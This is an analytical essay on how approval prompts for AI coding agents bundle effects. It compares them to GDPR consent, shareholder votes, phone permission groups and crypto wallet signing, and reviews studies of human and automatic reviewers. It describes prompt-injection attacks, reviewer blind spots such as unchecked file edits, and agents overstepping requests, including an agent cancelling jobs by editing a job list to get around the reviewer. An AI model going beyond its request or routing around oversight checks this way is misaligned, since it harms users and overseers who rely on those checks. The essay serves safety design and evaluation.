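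Apple argued that it was asking shareholders only one thing, whether to amend the articles. Sullivan answered that, by this reasoning, the rule would apply to almost nothing. Asking someone to approve "Run the release script" is one question in the same sense. Apple also said that other companies bundled such changes, but Sullivan thought this showed only that nobody had challenged those companies. Apple claimed that every change favoured shareholders, and he replied that shareholders should judge that themselves.

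Sullivan found one of Apple's arguments harder. Companies may combine "ministerial or technical" matters that don't affect shareholders' substantive rights, and Apple said that everything except the preferred shares qualified. But Apple also complained that a delay would cost money, because the new share value would reduce state fees, and Sullivan thought this contradicted its claim that the change was merely technical. He added that even purely technical items might sway votes on the important item.

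On 22 February 2013, five days before the meeting, Sullivan barred Apple from accepting votes on the proposal. The order was preliminary and rested on a finding that the shareholders would probably win, so it does not fully define a separate matter. The law firm Davis Polk wrote the next year, in *SEC Staff Issues Further Guidance on the Proxy “Unbundling” Rule*, that the case had highlighted how unclear the rules were. New guidance from the SEC's staff set a bright-line rule only for changes to share-based pay plans.

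Apple's voting materials described all four changes, but Sullivan still saw harm in making shareholders cast a vote that did not represent their views, whatever the result. A release prompt that listed all five effects above a single yes button would solve O'Neill's problem but not this one. A developer who wanted to publish but not to send the emails would have to approve both, and the record would make it look as though they wanted both.

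### A test for separate decisions

Recital 43 and the SEC's rule suggest a test for designing approval prompts. Two effects need separate decisions when a reasonable person could want one without the other and the system could produce them separately.

A reasonable developer could want to publish the package today and email subscribers on Monday, and the script could publish without emailing, so the two need separate decisions. Few people would announce a package that hasn't been published, so the harness can offer the emails as an option under the publication. The nightly job also needs its own decision, since many people who want to publish once don't want to publish every night.

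Some effects can't be separated. Publishing a package in a public registry lets strangers download and inspect it. A developer might want to publish without allowing that, but no system can offer this, so a second checkbox would present a choice that doesn't exist. The prompt should state both effects and let the developer accept or refuse them together. Under the GDPR, some cases of this kind don't rely on consent at all. A shop needs a customer's address to deliver a parcel, so according to the EDPB it should rely on the contract instead of asking for consent. The SEC's staff also accept a single vote on terms that are inextricably intertwined, such as a lower dividend that investors accept in exchange for a later repayment date.

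Often, though, effects are inseparable only because someone built the system that way. Whoever wrote the release script put five steps in one file, and a software company that wanted fewer refusals could do the same on purpose. The test should therefore be whether the effects could be separated with a modest amount of work. People may disagree about what counts as modest, and it matters who has the burden of proof. Under the GDPR, the organisation has to prove that consent was free.

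The test also requires too many decisions. Many download tools keep spare copies of files to save time later. Someone could want the download without the copies, and the tool could provide that, but hardly anyone wants to be asked. Every extra question takes attention, so the test needs a threshold, and the one from Montgomery is a reasonable candidate. An effect would count if a reasonable person would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the system should know that this user would. This threshold can be hard to apply, as with Apple's share value. A thousandth of a cent looks trivial, but Apple expected the change to save money. Small effects can also add up, as when a script contacts an outside server once for each of 10,000 files.

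### How far the comparison holds

Applying these rules to approval prompts relies on analogy, since none of them was written for that purpose. The patient, the customer and the shareholder each give consent that someone else will rely on. The party asking usually knows more about what will follow, and it chooses how to word and group the questions. A person approving an agent's action is in a similar position, because the model wrote the command and the harness composed the prompt.

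The analogy is weaker in other respects. An agent's user has normally asked for the work, whereas a researcher approaches a donor. In a discussion of O'Neill's paper, Margaret Turner-Warwick suggested replacing the term "informed consent" with "informed request" for treatments such as surgery, and her phrase may suit agents better. People who delegate a job expect some details to be settled without them, which is a reason to let one approval cover more than research ethics would allow. Requests for approval can also come faster. Apple's shareholders had about seven weeks to consider six proposals, while a developer may see more than six prompts in an hour.

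A well-divided prompt may also go to the wrong person. *Consent as a compositional act* (2024), which builds on Manson and O'Neill, breaks consent into who gives it, what they consent to and who receives it. Splitting the release prompt clarifies only what the developer consents to. It doesn't entitle the developer to agree to the deletion on behalf of colleagues who still use the database, or determine whether a subagent may rely on permission the developer gave to the main agent.

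## How well do people check approval prompts, and does software do better?

A developer who clicks yes without reading the prompt has hardly consented to the release, let alone to the emails. Anthropic measured how closely people check prompts in a study it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

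The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester approved. It allowed 6 that a tester refused.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the software reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer stopped alone. The testers refused just 5% of the commands that the reviewer allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that the reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

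### Habituation

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. This pattern fits *habituation*, the decline in attention to a prompt as similar prompts recur. After dozens of harmless prompts, reading the next one feels like wasted effort, and clicking yes lets the work continue.

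People were approving prompts out of habit long before AI agents existed. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to Accept?*, varied a consent dialog for 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People agreed more often when the dialog looked more like a software licence, presumably because they were used to clicking "accept" on licences. But people don't ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about a website's security certificate but only a third of Firefox's, and they clicked through a quarter or fewer of the warnings about malware and phishing.

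Habituation during the session can't explain most of the misses in Anthropic's study, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought habits from other software, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared what happened to a test environment. Habituation may not explain the decline either, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic does not report whether the timing of the dangerous command was random.

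### Why people reject plans but not commands

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of individual permission requests in ordinary use. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A perfectly attentive person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were harmless, so neither figure is proof of carelessness. The study avoids this problem by planting a command that everyone should have refused.

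Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of commands. Habituation may explain part of the gap, since one plan can lead to dozens of commands. Many plan rejections are also probably requests for a revision, because a Claude Code user rejects a plan by picking "No, keep planning" and telling the agent what to change. Refusing a command, by contrast, holds up work the user has already asked for. Plans are also easier to judge because they are in ordinary language and the user knows the goal, whereas judging a command requires knowing what it does.

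*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. The results suggest that people mainly watch whether an agent is doing the task as they intended. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer had requested (51%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

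Developers who check code carefully don't necessarily check commands carefully. Of those who said they closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among other developers, the figure was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much developers used agents.

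Developers who compared files before and after a change were more careful about four of the seven kinds of action in the survey, including access to secrets and destructive commands. Wu and colleagues point out that a comparison gives people something concrete to check. All these answers are self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

### What the 13.6% does and doesn't measure

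Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it announced that the product would become the default. The testers weren't risking their own projects. A developer whose production database was at risk would probably refuse more often, though the study can't show how much more. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because software that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

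The main limitation for bundled approvals is that the study tested people on a command whose text revealed the danger. If the prompt had left out the dangerous effect, nearly all the testers would presumably have missed it, including most of the 143 who refused, and nothing in the results suggests that the reviewer would have caught it.

People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who decided on every action blocked 60% of those seven and allowed 94% of the actions that the task required. Their prompts described each action in plain language, with the recipient, the amount of money or the data involved.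 Most blocked a public announcement that the user was travelling, but only 12% blocked an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome.

Yan's study is only loosely comparable to Anthropic's. More than a third of Yan's prompts went beyond the task, so refusing was routine, and 18 prompts may be too few for people to start approving out of habit. Participants had also just answered questions about what an assistant should do without asking, which may have made them more cautious.

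For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model screened the 18 actions and passed ten to the participant to decide, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. A third group wrote rules in advance, but chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved two thirds of the out-of-scope actions that those rules sent back to them.

People notice even less when nothing on the screen states the problem. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks with agents set up to behave as if an attacker had compromised them. In one task, a hidden note in a job applicant's CV skewed the agent's ranking of candidates. In another, a tampered tool description made an AI travel agent inflate the price of one option. Among participants who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% later reported noticing anything unusual and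 2.7% could describe the attack. The share who noticed something was 20% among those who saw a reminder next to every answer and 25% among those who got an alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious.

The interrupting alert helped most where checking was easy. It raised the share of participants who noticed the attack from 6% to 40% when the agent wrote a cover letter, but only from 8% to 15% when it compared travel options. Participants who saw reminders or alerts and still missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards. Li and colleagues measured what people reported afterwards rather than what they refused, and they give inconsistent group sizes, so the percentages are rough. Their tasks are still more like the release script than a planted command is, because participants had to look beyond the screen to find the harm.

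### How the automatic reviewer decides

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the harness first applies the user's rules, then allows read-only actions and most file edits inside the project folder. Everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to a separate model for review. The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again with step-by-step reasoning. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the harness goes back to asking the user.

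The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls apart from simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. The harness also removes tool outputs, so a malicious web page can't influence the reviewer directly. Anthropic accepts that the reviewer will sometimes lack information it needs. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up.

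This design limits what the reviewer can do about bundles. The reviewer's instructions are to judge an action by its real effect, to treat commands joined with `&&` as one action, and to judge the contents of any script the agent wrote. But the release script was in the project before the agent started. If the agent opened the file, the contents came back as a tool result, and the harness removes tool results. The reviewer would have information about the deletion only if the user, the project's instructions or one of the agent's tool calls mentioned it. Otherwise it has little more information than the developer who reads the prompt.

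The harness does give the reviewer a few facts from other sources. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to the code, it runs `git status` and tells the reviewer whether there are any. Anthropic says the reviewer also checks whether a push goes to a public destination. Neither check covers the contents of a script or a downloaded program. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on the August announcement, describes a package whose instructions include running `fetch-model-files` before the tests. If that program is malicious and copies the user's data to an attacker, he is not sure how any version of the reviewer could prevent it.

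The reviewer must also work out what the user has agreed to. In Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. The reviewer can check whether an action goes further than the request. An Anthropic employee once asked for read-only access to billing, and the reviewer blocked the agent when it chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account.

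### Error rates in different tests

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' work, and the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Because that last sample is small, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

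In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but mistook something the user said for permission. For example, the reviewer took "Clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push, which the user hadn't mentioned. O'Neill warned against the same inference, that someone who consents to an action under one description consents to everything done under that description.

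In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the reviewer in April on deliberately ambiguous requests. Their 128 prompts asked an agent to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files, with similar items nearby that it had to leave alone. For instance, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covered the user's job but not a colleague's. Of the 253 changes the agent attempted, 142 involved something outside the request, and 115 of those (81%) went through.

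Many out-of-scope changes went through because the reviewer never examined them. The agent made 93 of its changes by editing files in the project folder, and all 51 of the out-of-scope edits succeeded. For example, when the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent could delete the job's entry from the file that listed the jobs. The reviewer also did badly on the 160 changes it did examine, allowing 64 of the 91 that were out of scope (70%) and blocking 22 of the 69 legitimate ones (32%). Agents completed 33% of the tasks safely with the reviewer on and 30% with no checks.

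| Test | Who or what checked | What they should have stopped | Share that went through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, planted commands | Paid testers | 1,053 plainly dangerous commands | 86% |
| Anthropic, planted commands | Automatic reviewer | The same commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, employees' sessions | Automatic reviewer | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues | Automatic reviewer, with file edits unchecked | 142 out-of-scope changes | 81% |
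| Yan, every action | People outside the software industry | Seven out-of-scope actions each | 40% |
| Yan, after a model flagged the action | People outside the software industry | The same seven actions | 46% |

Only the first two rows compare people with Claude Code's reviewer on the same commands. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% directly with Anthropic's 17%, because their tests deliberately put forbidden targets next to permitted ones. Their simulated systems also kept the list of jobs in the project folder. If a real cluster keeps its own list, editing a local copy doesn't cancel any jobs. However, some projects contain files that control live systems.

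Ji and colleagues did not test people on the same requests. An attentive person might do much better than the reviewer, because a user usually knows which jobs are theirs and the reviewer can't look this up. After 50 prompts, though, the same person might not read the job number.

In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, the rate of serious unrequested harm was 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% under automatic review. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users choose their own mode and those with riskier work may prefer to approve actions themselves. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

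### What has changed since the stress test

The reviewer began as an optional research preview for Team plans, announced in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It became the default on every plan in version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Some newer rules cover cases like those in the stress test. By default, the reviewer now blocks commands on a shared cluster that would affect more than the resource the user named, such as other people's jobs. It also blocks deleting a database or similar resource if the agent didn't create it and the user didn't name it. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the reviewer. After Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, and it also got better at catching attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

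Other rules have loosened. Since version 2.1.211, an agent may normally push to any branch of the project's repository, including the main one, unless the content or branch name raises a concern. If the agent ran the release script's push as a separate command, the reviewer would probably allow it.

File edits in the project folder are still exempt from review, except in a few protected locations that Anthropic lists, such as the agent's own configuration. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tested version 2.1.288, also reports that file operations in the working directory skip the reviewer. Anthropic exempts these edits because people can inspect them later in the version history. This works well for source code, but if a file controls a live system, an edit may do damage before anyone looks. The new rules may have lowered the 70% miss rate for changes the reviewer examines, but they don't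 affect edits that skip review.

### Are people still needed?

Wang and colleagues argue that people are indispensable because only they can supply intent. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves a lot out, and even a perfect model can't recover information the user never gave. They add that a reviewing model may be vulnerable to the same attacks as the agent, and that a rule or a person's approval removes the need for software to guess. As further support, they note that no product in their April survey left this judgement to a model.

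Anthropic argues from how people behave. If they often approve prompts by reflex, their approval is weak evidence of what they want. But Anthropic calls its reviewer "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Wang and colleagues say today's prompts turn users into "OK-button machines". They want fewer and better questions, with software approving low-risk actions and people deciding on the rest.

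Their argument from industry practice was soon out of date, because Claude Code made automatic review a default four months after the survey. Their argument about attacks is also somewhat weaker now. The reviewer never reads the tool results that carry most hidden instructions, and in tests Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of the 720 attacks on each of three Claude models succeeded with the reviewer on. Most of this resistance comes from the models themselves, though, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded with all permission checks off.

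The argument about missing information is the strongest. Ji's ambiguous requests and the "Clean up the PR" case both depend on what the user meant, and no reviewer can know that a colleague wants the emails held until Monday unless someone has said so. But people can supply this information in the request, the plan or the project's instructions, when they are paying attention, rather than at the fortieth prompt. The reviewer treats a message such as "don't push until I review" as a reason to block, although Anthropic warns that this can stop working if the harness shortens a long conversation and drops the message.

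On this evidence, software should handle routine checks for visible dangers, and people should focus on plans and on the few actions that depend on something only they know. Similarly, the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether an action matched their request and whether they could undo it. The study recommends making important actions easier to review without constant interruptions.

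Claude Code already lets users divide the work this way. For example, a user can require a prompt for every `git push` and leave other commands to the reviewer. But that rule would not catch the push inside the release script.

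## What happened when phones grouped and split permissions?

A user who makes Claude Code ask before every `git push` has to decide which actions belong under one rule, and phone makers have long faced a similar problem. An app on Android or iOS needs the matching permission to read contacts, track location or send text messages. Both systems have repeatedly changed how many permissions one answer from the user covers. Android asks the user to approve only what it calls dangerous permissions, which mostly protect private data, and grants others, such as internet access, automatically.

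### One list at installation

Before Android 6, released in 2015, a person installing an app saw a list of the permissions it requested and could either accept them all or cancel. If a map app requested access to contacts, someone who didn't want to share them had to find a different app.

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues reported how people used this screen. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. In the lab, participants looked for a coupon app, and after they had passed the permissions page, the researchers asked what had been on it. Of the 24 participants analyzed, four (17%) had looked at the permissions, ten knew the page listed them but hadn't looked, and ten had never noticed them. In the online survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. The lab sample is tiny,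 but its result is close to the survey's.

The survey also asked each person three questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 people answered all three correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, but just over half of all answers included at least one correct option. Some errors probably came from the way Android grouped permissions, because it listed the permission to make phone calls under the large heading "Services that cost you money". Nearly as many people thought this permission let an app charge their credit card (32%) as knew that it let the app place calls (35%).

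A fifth of the lab participants could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. But the permission list also encouraged developers to ask for too much. Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues explain in *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps* (2020) that users originally had to approve every update that added a dangerous permission. Many developers therefore asked for extra permissions in the first version, so that later versions could use them without a new request.

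Google then relaxed the rule for updates. The Hacker News (2014) reported that people installing an app from Google's store now approved whole groups of permissions, and that an automatic update could add more permissions from those groups without a warning.

### Requests at the moment of use

iOS has asked for permissions while the app is running since 2012, and Android since version 6. The system waits until the app first needs, say, the camera, and the person can refuse the camera and still keep the app. The answer then normally applies to later uses as well.

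Phones could not have asked for permission at every use. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people phones with a modified version of Android for a week and logged 27 million requests for protected resources. Apps obtained sensitive data, mostly location, about 5,100 times a day per person, or once every 17 seconds. Three quarters of all requests came when the person had no sign that the app was running, usually because the screen was off.

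At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app used a sensitive permission. Participants said they would have blocked 149 of 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. They objected to 29% of the requests from apps they could see and 43% of those from apps in the background. Someone's answer while using an app may therefore differ from the one they would give after putting the phone away.

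People refused less often when refusing had consequences. Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues followed 157 people with Android 6 or later for six weeks and asked for their reasons right after they granted or refused a permission (*Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*). Participants granted 84% of requests, although about half refused at least one. In 68% of grants they wanted a feature that needed the permission, and in 10% they wanted the permission screen to go away. The three most common reasons for refusing, each given in about 40% of refusals, were that the app shouldn't need the permission, that it would probably work without it, and that the participant could still grant it later.

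The drop from 35% to 16% doesn't mean that people had become careless. Blocking a request in a survey has no consequences, whereas refusing a real one may break the feature the person has just opened. The earlier participants also judged background uses, which Android 6 doesn't prompt for again once the person has agreed.

Bonné's participants said they minded giving access in 10% of the cases where they granted it. In the exit survey, they were "not at all comfortable" with 29% of the past grants they were asked about. The two figures cover different grants, and the exit survey described the access more concretely, for example as seeing the user's photos instead of using "storage". The wording may explain much of the gap, which would mean that some people had granted access without thinking of what it included, such as their photos.

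In a study of 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, Cao, Xia and colleagues found that people were more than twice as likely to deny a permission request if they hadn't expected it.

### How a permission group grows

Android 6 still didn't ask about each permission separately. It put the dangerous permissions into nine groups and asked about a group. Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026), in *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, use the example of an app that reads login codes from text messages:

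1. The developer lists the permission to read text messages in a file inside the app.
2. When the app first needs it, Android asks whether to allow the app to send and view text messages. The question is the same whichever permission in the group the app wants.
3. The user agrees, and Android grants the permission to read.
4. An update, which the phone usually installs by itself, adds the permission to send. Android finds that the app already has a permission from this group and grants the new one without asking.
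5. The app can now send messages, including to expensive premium-rate numbers. To stop this, the user has to switch off the whole group, and then the app can't read login codes either.

The prompt in this example mentions sending, so a careful reader would know about it. Other prompts leave things out. The Phone group's prompt asks whether an app may "make and manage phone calls", but approving it also lets the app read the phone's unique ID, which can identify the same user across apps. Access to the ID is therefore a side effect, like the release script's deletion.

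Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, tested what people thought such prompts covered. They showed 359 Android and iPhone users four prompts each and asked what the app could do after the user agreed. Only 6.1% answered correctly for all four prompts. About three quarters of those who saw the Phone prompt didn't know about the unique ID. Many also thought a permission covered more than it did. For example, 41% of Android users believed the camera permission let an app read existing pictures.

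On Android, 81% of people fully understood the Location prompt, but only 8% fully understood the Contacts prompt and 10% the Phone prompt, which cover more permissions. Shen and colleagues conclude that people misunderstand larger groups more often. The trend is plausible but not statistically significant, and they compared only four group sizes. In a second survey, with 1,200 people, those who understood a permission were less likely to grant it in three of six comparisons, and the other three showed no significant difference.

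To test the silent grant, Calciati and colleagues modified a real app that reminds people of their contacts' birthdays so that it also sent a list of the user's online accounts to the researchers' server. The update needed a new permission, but the app already had another from the Contacts group, so Android granted it without asking the user. They then examined 2,865,553 releases of real apps. In a representative app store, about 17% of apps had at some point added a dangerous permission that Android would grant in this way, and apps used over 56% of those permissions.

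Akanji and colleagues also found 17%, or 381,026 of the 2.2 million apps with more than one version in their data. Both studies compared the permission lists of successive versions and assumed that the user had granted the earlier permission. Some users will have refused it, so the studies counted opportunities for silent grants. The 17% figure also covers each app's whole history. The number of apps adding permissions this way peaked at about 22,000 in 2016 and was roughly 500 to 2,700 a year from 2022 to 2024, though these counts depend on how many apps the archive collected.

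Few of these apps seem to be malicious. Akanji's main analysis counted an app as malware if at least 20 antivirus programs flagged it, and by that measure 98% of the apps that gained permissions silently were not malware. Malware gained permissions silently slightly more often than other apps, but most of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how many permissions each app requested.

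The mechanism still worked on phones with Android 16. The researchers installed a test app for each of the nine groups, granted it one permission, then updated it to request another from the same group. Android granted the second permission every time, with no prompt or notification.

### Smaller groups and shorter grants

Phone makers have since divided permissions by kind, time and precision:

| Year | Change | What a person can decide separately |
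|---|---|---|
| 2017 | iOS 11 offers location access "only while in use" | Use of location in the foreground and the background |
| 2018 | Android 9 takes call history out of the Phone group | Reading past calls and making new ones |
| 2019–2020 | iOS 13 (for location) and Android 11 offer one-time grants | This use and later uses |
| 2020–2021 | iOS 14 and Android 12 offer approximate location | A rough area and an exact position |
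| 2022 | Android 13 divides access to media | Pictures, video and audio, at least in the prompt |
| 2023 | Android 14 offers partial access to photos | Chosen photos and the whole library |

Offering users a choice can also help them understand what each option allows. Of the iPhone users in Shen's survey who saw a prompt with the "only while in use" button, 83% understood that "always allow" included access in the background. In a 2013 study, before that button existed, as few as 17% of participants knew that apps in the background might have the same access as apps on the screen. The two studies used different questions and different participants, so the button may explain only part of the difference.

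Silent additions in the text-message and call-history groups fell by 80% between 2017 and 2020. Android separated call history from phone calls in 2018, but Google's store also began to restrict both groups to apps the user had chosen as their default for calls or messages. Nobody can tell from these numbers how much of the drop the split caused.

The media split shows that a finer prompt can leave a coarse permission in place. If an app that has permission for photos adds video in an update, Android 16 grants it without asking. Android's settings show one switch for "Photos and videos", so the user can't withdraw one and keep the other. An app with access only to photos can also gain the older, broader storage permission through an update, again without a prompt. Akanji and colleagues counted 1,073 silent additions in the storage group in 2022 and 8,159 in 2023. Some of that rise may be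 harmless, because an app that replaced the old permission with the new, narrower ones would probably count as gaining permissions.

Apps built for earlier versions of Android caused a different problem, because Android 6 to 9 still gave them all their permissions at installation. Shen and colleagues found at least one such app on 62% of 4,636 phones in 2018. The phones' owners may not be typical, because they had all installed a permission-checking app. In the researchers' survey of 180 Android users, 38% wrongly expected these apps to ask again later.

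Akanji and colleagues also tried notifying users when an update silently gave an app a new permission. Their test app compared each update with the previous version, and on one phone with 214 apps it sent 23 notifications in 96 days, about one every four days. One phone is little evidence of how users would react, but the result suggests that such notices needn't be frequent.

### Predicting the answer

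If asking only at first use is too crude and asking at every use is impossible, software could try to predict the person's answer. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 131 people over six weeks. About once a day, each participant's phone asked whether they would have allowed an access that had just happened. Participants wanted to deny 60% of the 4,224 requests, though their answers had no effect on the phone.

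Android's method applied a person's first answer about an app and a permission to all later requests. The researchers first calculated how often that answer would have matched the person's later ones. For the median participant, it matched 85% of them. The method did well for the 53% of participants who allowed or denied almost everything. For the others, whose answers depended partly on whether they could see the app, it matched only 64%.

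The researchers then trained a model to predict each person's answers from other people's answers and that person's first few. It used the permission requested, whether the app was visible and how often the person had refused similar requests. After 12 answers from a person, it predicted later ones with 96.8% accuracy. Without any answers from the person, it was 67% accurate overall and only 56% accurate for people who decided case by case. The model therefore reduced the need to ask people but didn't remove it. For ten participants, the model stayed unsure about some requests, and its median accuracy for them was about 60%.

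At 5,100 accesses a day, the figure from the 2015 study, an error rate of 3.2% would mean about 160 wrong decisions a day. Wijesekera and colleagues note that wrongly allowing access is worse than wrongly denying it, because a user can grant access later but can't take back data an app has already seen. They also assumed that no app would try to fool the model.

### What carries over to agents

Phone permission groups often fail the test proposed earlier for separate decisions. A reasonable person could let an app read login codes without letting it send messages, and Android could easily ask about each because it already defines them as separate permissions. Google grouped them to show people fewer prompts, and harnesses offer "don't ask again" for the same reason.

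Like a permission group, a standing rule for `npm test` can come to allow more than the user approved, because a colleague can add a step to the script it runs. Akanji's results suggest that this will usually happen without bad intentions, so blocking malicious changes wouldn't prevent most cases. A harness could copy Akanji's notification and tell the user when a script covered by a standing permission has changed.

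The media split also shows that a harness's saved permissions and settings page have to keep the distinctions made in its prompt. Suppose a prompt lets a developer approve publishing a package but refuse emailing subscribers. If the harness then saves a rule for the whole release script, the next release can send the emails anyway.

Apple requires developers to explain why an iPhone app requests a permission, and the explanation appears inside the system's own prompt. In Shen's survey, 55% of iPhone users didn't know that the developer had written it. A person who reads "Run the test suite" above an AI agent's command may likewise not realise that the agent wrote the description.

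The approval rates are harder to compare. Bonné's participants made about 17 decisions each in six weeks, whereas a developer can see that many prompts in an hour. The phone users' 84% approval rate is therefore weak evidence of how people would answer the fortieth prompt of a session, when they may have become habituated.

The list of phone permissions is also much simpler to explain. Android 6 had 24 dangerous permissions, and the researchers could test every group. Permission to read contacts means roughly the same thing in every app. An agent with a command line can do almost anything its user can, and nobody has a complete list of the possible effects. A harness could group them under headings such as "publish", "delete" and "spend money", but each heading would cover a wide range of effects. For example, "delete" might mean deleting a temporary file or the only copy of a database.

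Most phone permissions control access to data or sensors, with a few exceptions such as sending messages and making calls. With agents, the harm often comes from the action itself. For example, an agent that is allowed to open the test database can still do damage by deleting it. One-time permission also helps less, since a single deletion is enough to do the damage. The prompt needs to name the specific database, a level of detail that no phone permission requires.

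Prediction would probably work less well for the same reason. Phone apps repeat the same few kinds of access thousands of times, so a dozen answers can reveal a pattern. A team may run its release script once a month, with different contents each time, so a model would have little to learn from.

The largest difference is in enforcement. When an app tries to read the phone's contact list, Android checks the permission no matter which part of the app's code makes the request, but a harness's rule for `git push` misses the push inside the release script. Android's protection has a similar gap when one app passes data to another. Akanji and colleagues found 307 pairs of apps from different developers in which one app could obtain data from the other without the user's approval. They tested 39 of these pairs on Android 16, using apps that held no dangerous permissions, and retrieved data such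 as contacts, login credentials or health records every time. An app could therefore get contacts from another app even if the phone's owner had refused it access to them.

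## What have cryptocurrency wallets shown about signing requests?

Blockchains enforce permissions more strictly than phones do. A blockchain is a shared record of who owns what, and many independent computers check every change to it against the same rules. On Ethereum, the blockchain studied in most of the research on this subject, nobody can move a person's money unless someone has used that person's secret key to sign something that allows it.

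A wallet is a program or small device that stores the key. When its owner clicks "confirm", the wallet uses the key to sign the request, and any computer on the network can check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the key authorised exactly that data, but not that they understood it.

Many requests go to a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that anyone can call. A contract can hold money, exchange one currency for another or call other contracts. The user normally sees only a website, which prepares the request and passes it to the wallet for confirmation. The website's role is therefore similar to an agent's, and the wallet's to a harness's.

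Once the network has recorded a transaction, no bank or administrator can reverse it, and a thief won't send the money back. Signing some messages costs nothing and changes nothing at the time, but someone else can later submit the signed message to the blockchain to withdraw the signer's money.

### Blind signing

Blind signing means approving a request that the wallet doesn't show in a form the person can understand. A contract call reaches the wallet as a long string of letters and digits that encodes the function, the amounts and the addresses. The string leaves out facts a reader needs. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* notes that a single token can appear as 1 followed by 18 zeros because the data doesn't include the number of decimal places.

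Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, asked 50 wallet users what they look at before signing. Most checked the amount (78%) and the recipient (71%), but few checked technical details such as the expiry time. About 64% mainly trusted a familiar wallet or brand, and 32% relied on data about the contract. Checking the amount and the recipient works for a payment, but the same two fields can appear in a request that lets the recipient withdraw money later.

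Thieves exploit this by presenting such a request as an ordinary login. The security company Scam Sniffer estimates that phishing took about $84 million from 106,000 wallet users in 2025, according to the research firm Four Pillars. In the 11 thefts of more than $1 million, 38% of the losses came from requests for permission to withdraw tokens later.

### Spending 100 tokens but approving all of them

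Many currencies on Ethereum are tokens, each with a contract that records how much everyone owns. Suppose a person has 5,000 tokens and wants to exchange 100 of them through an app. The app can't take them without permission, so the person first signs an approval that sets an *allowance*, the largest amount the app may withdraw. A second transaction then carries out the exchange.

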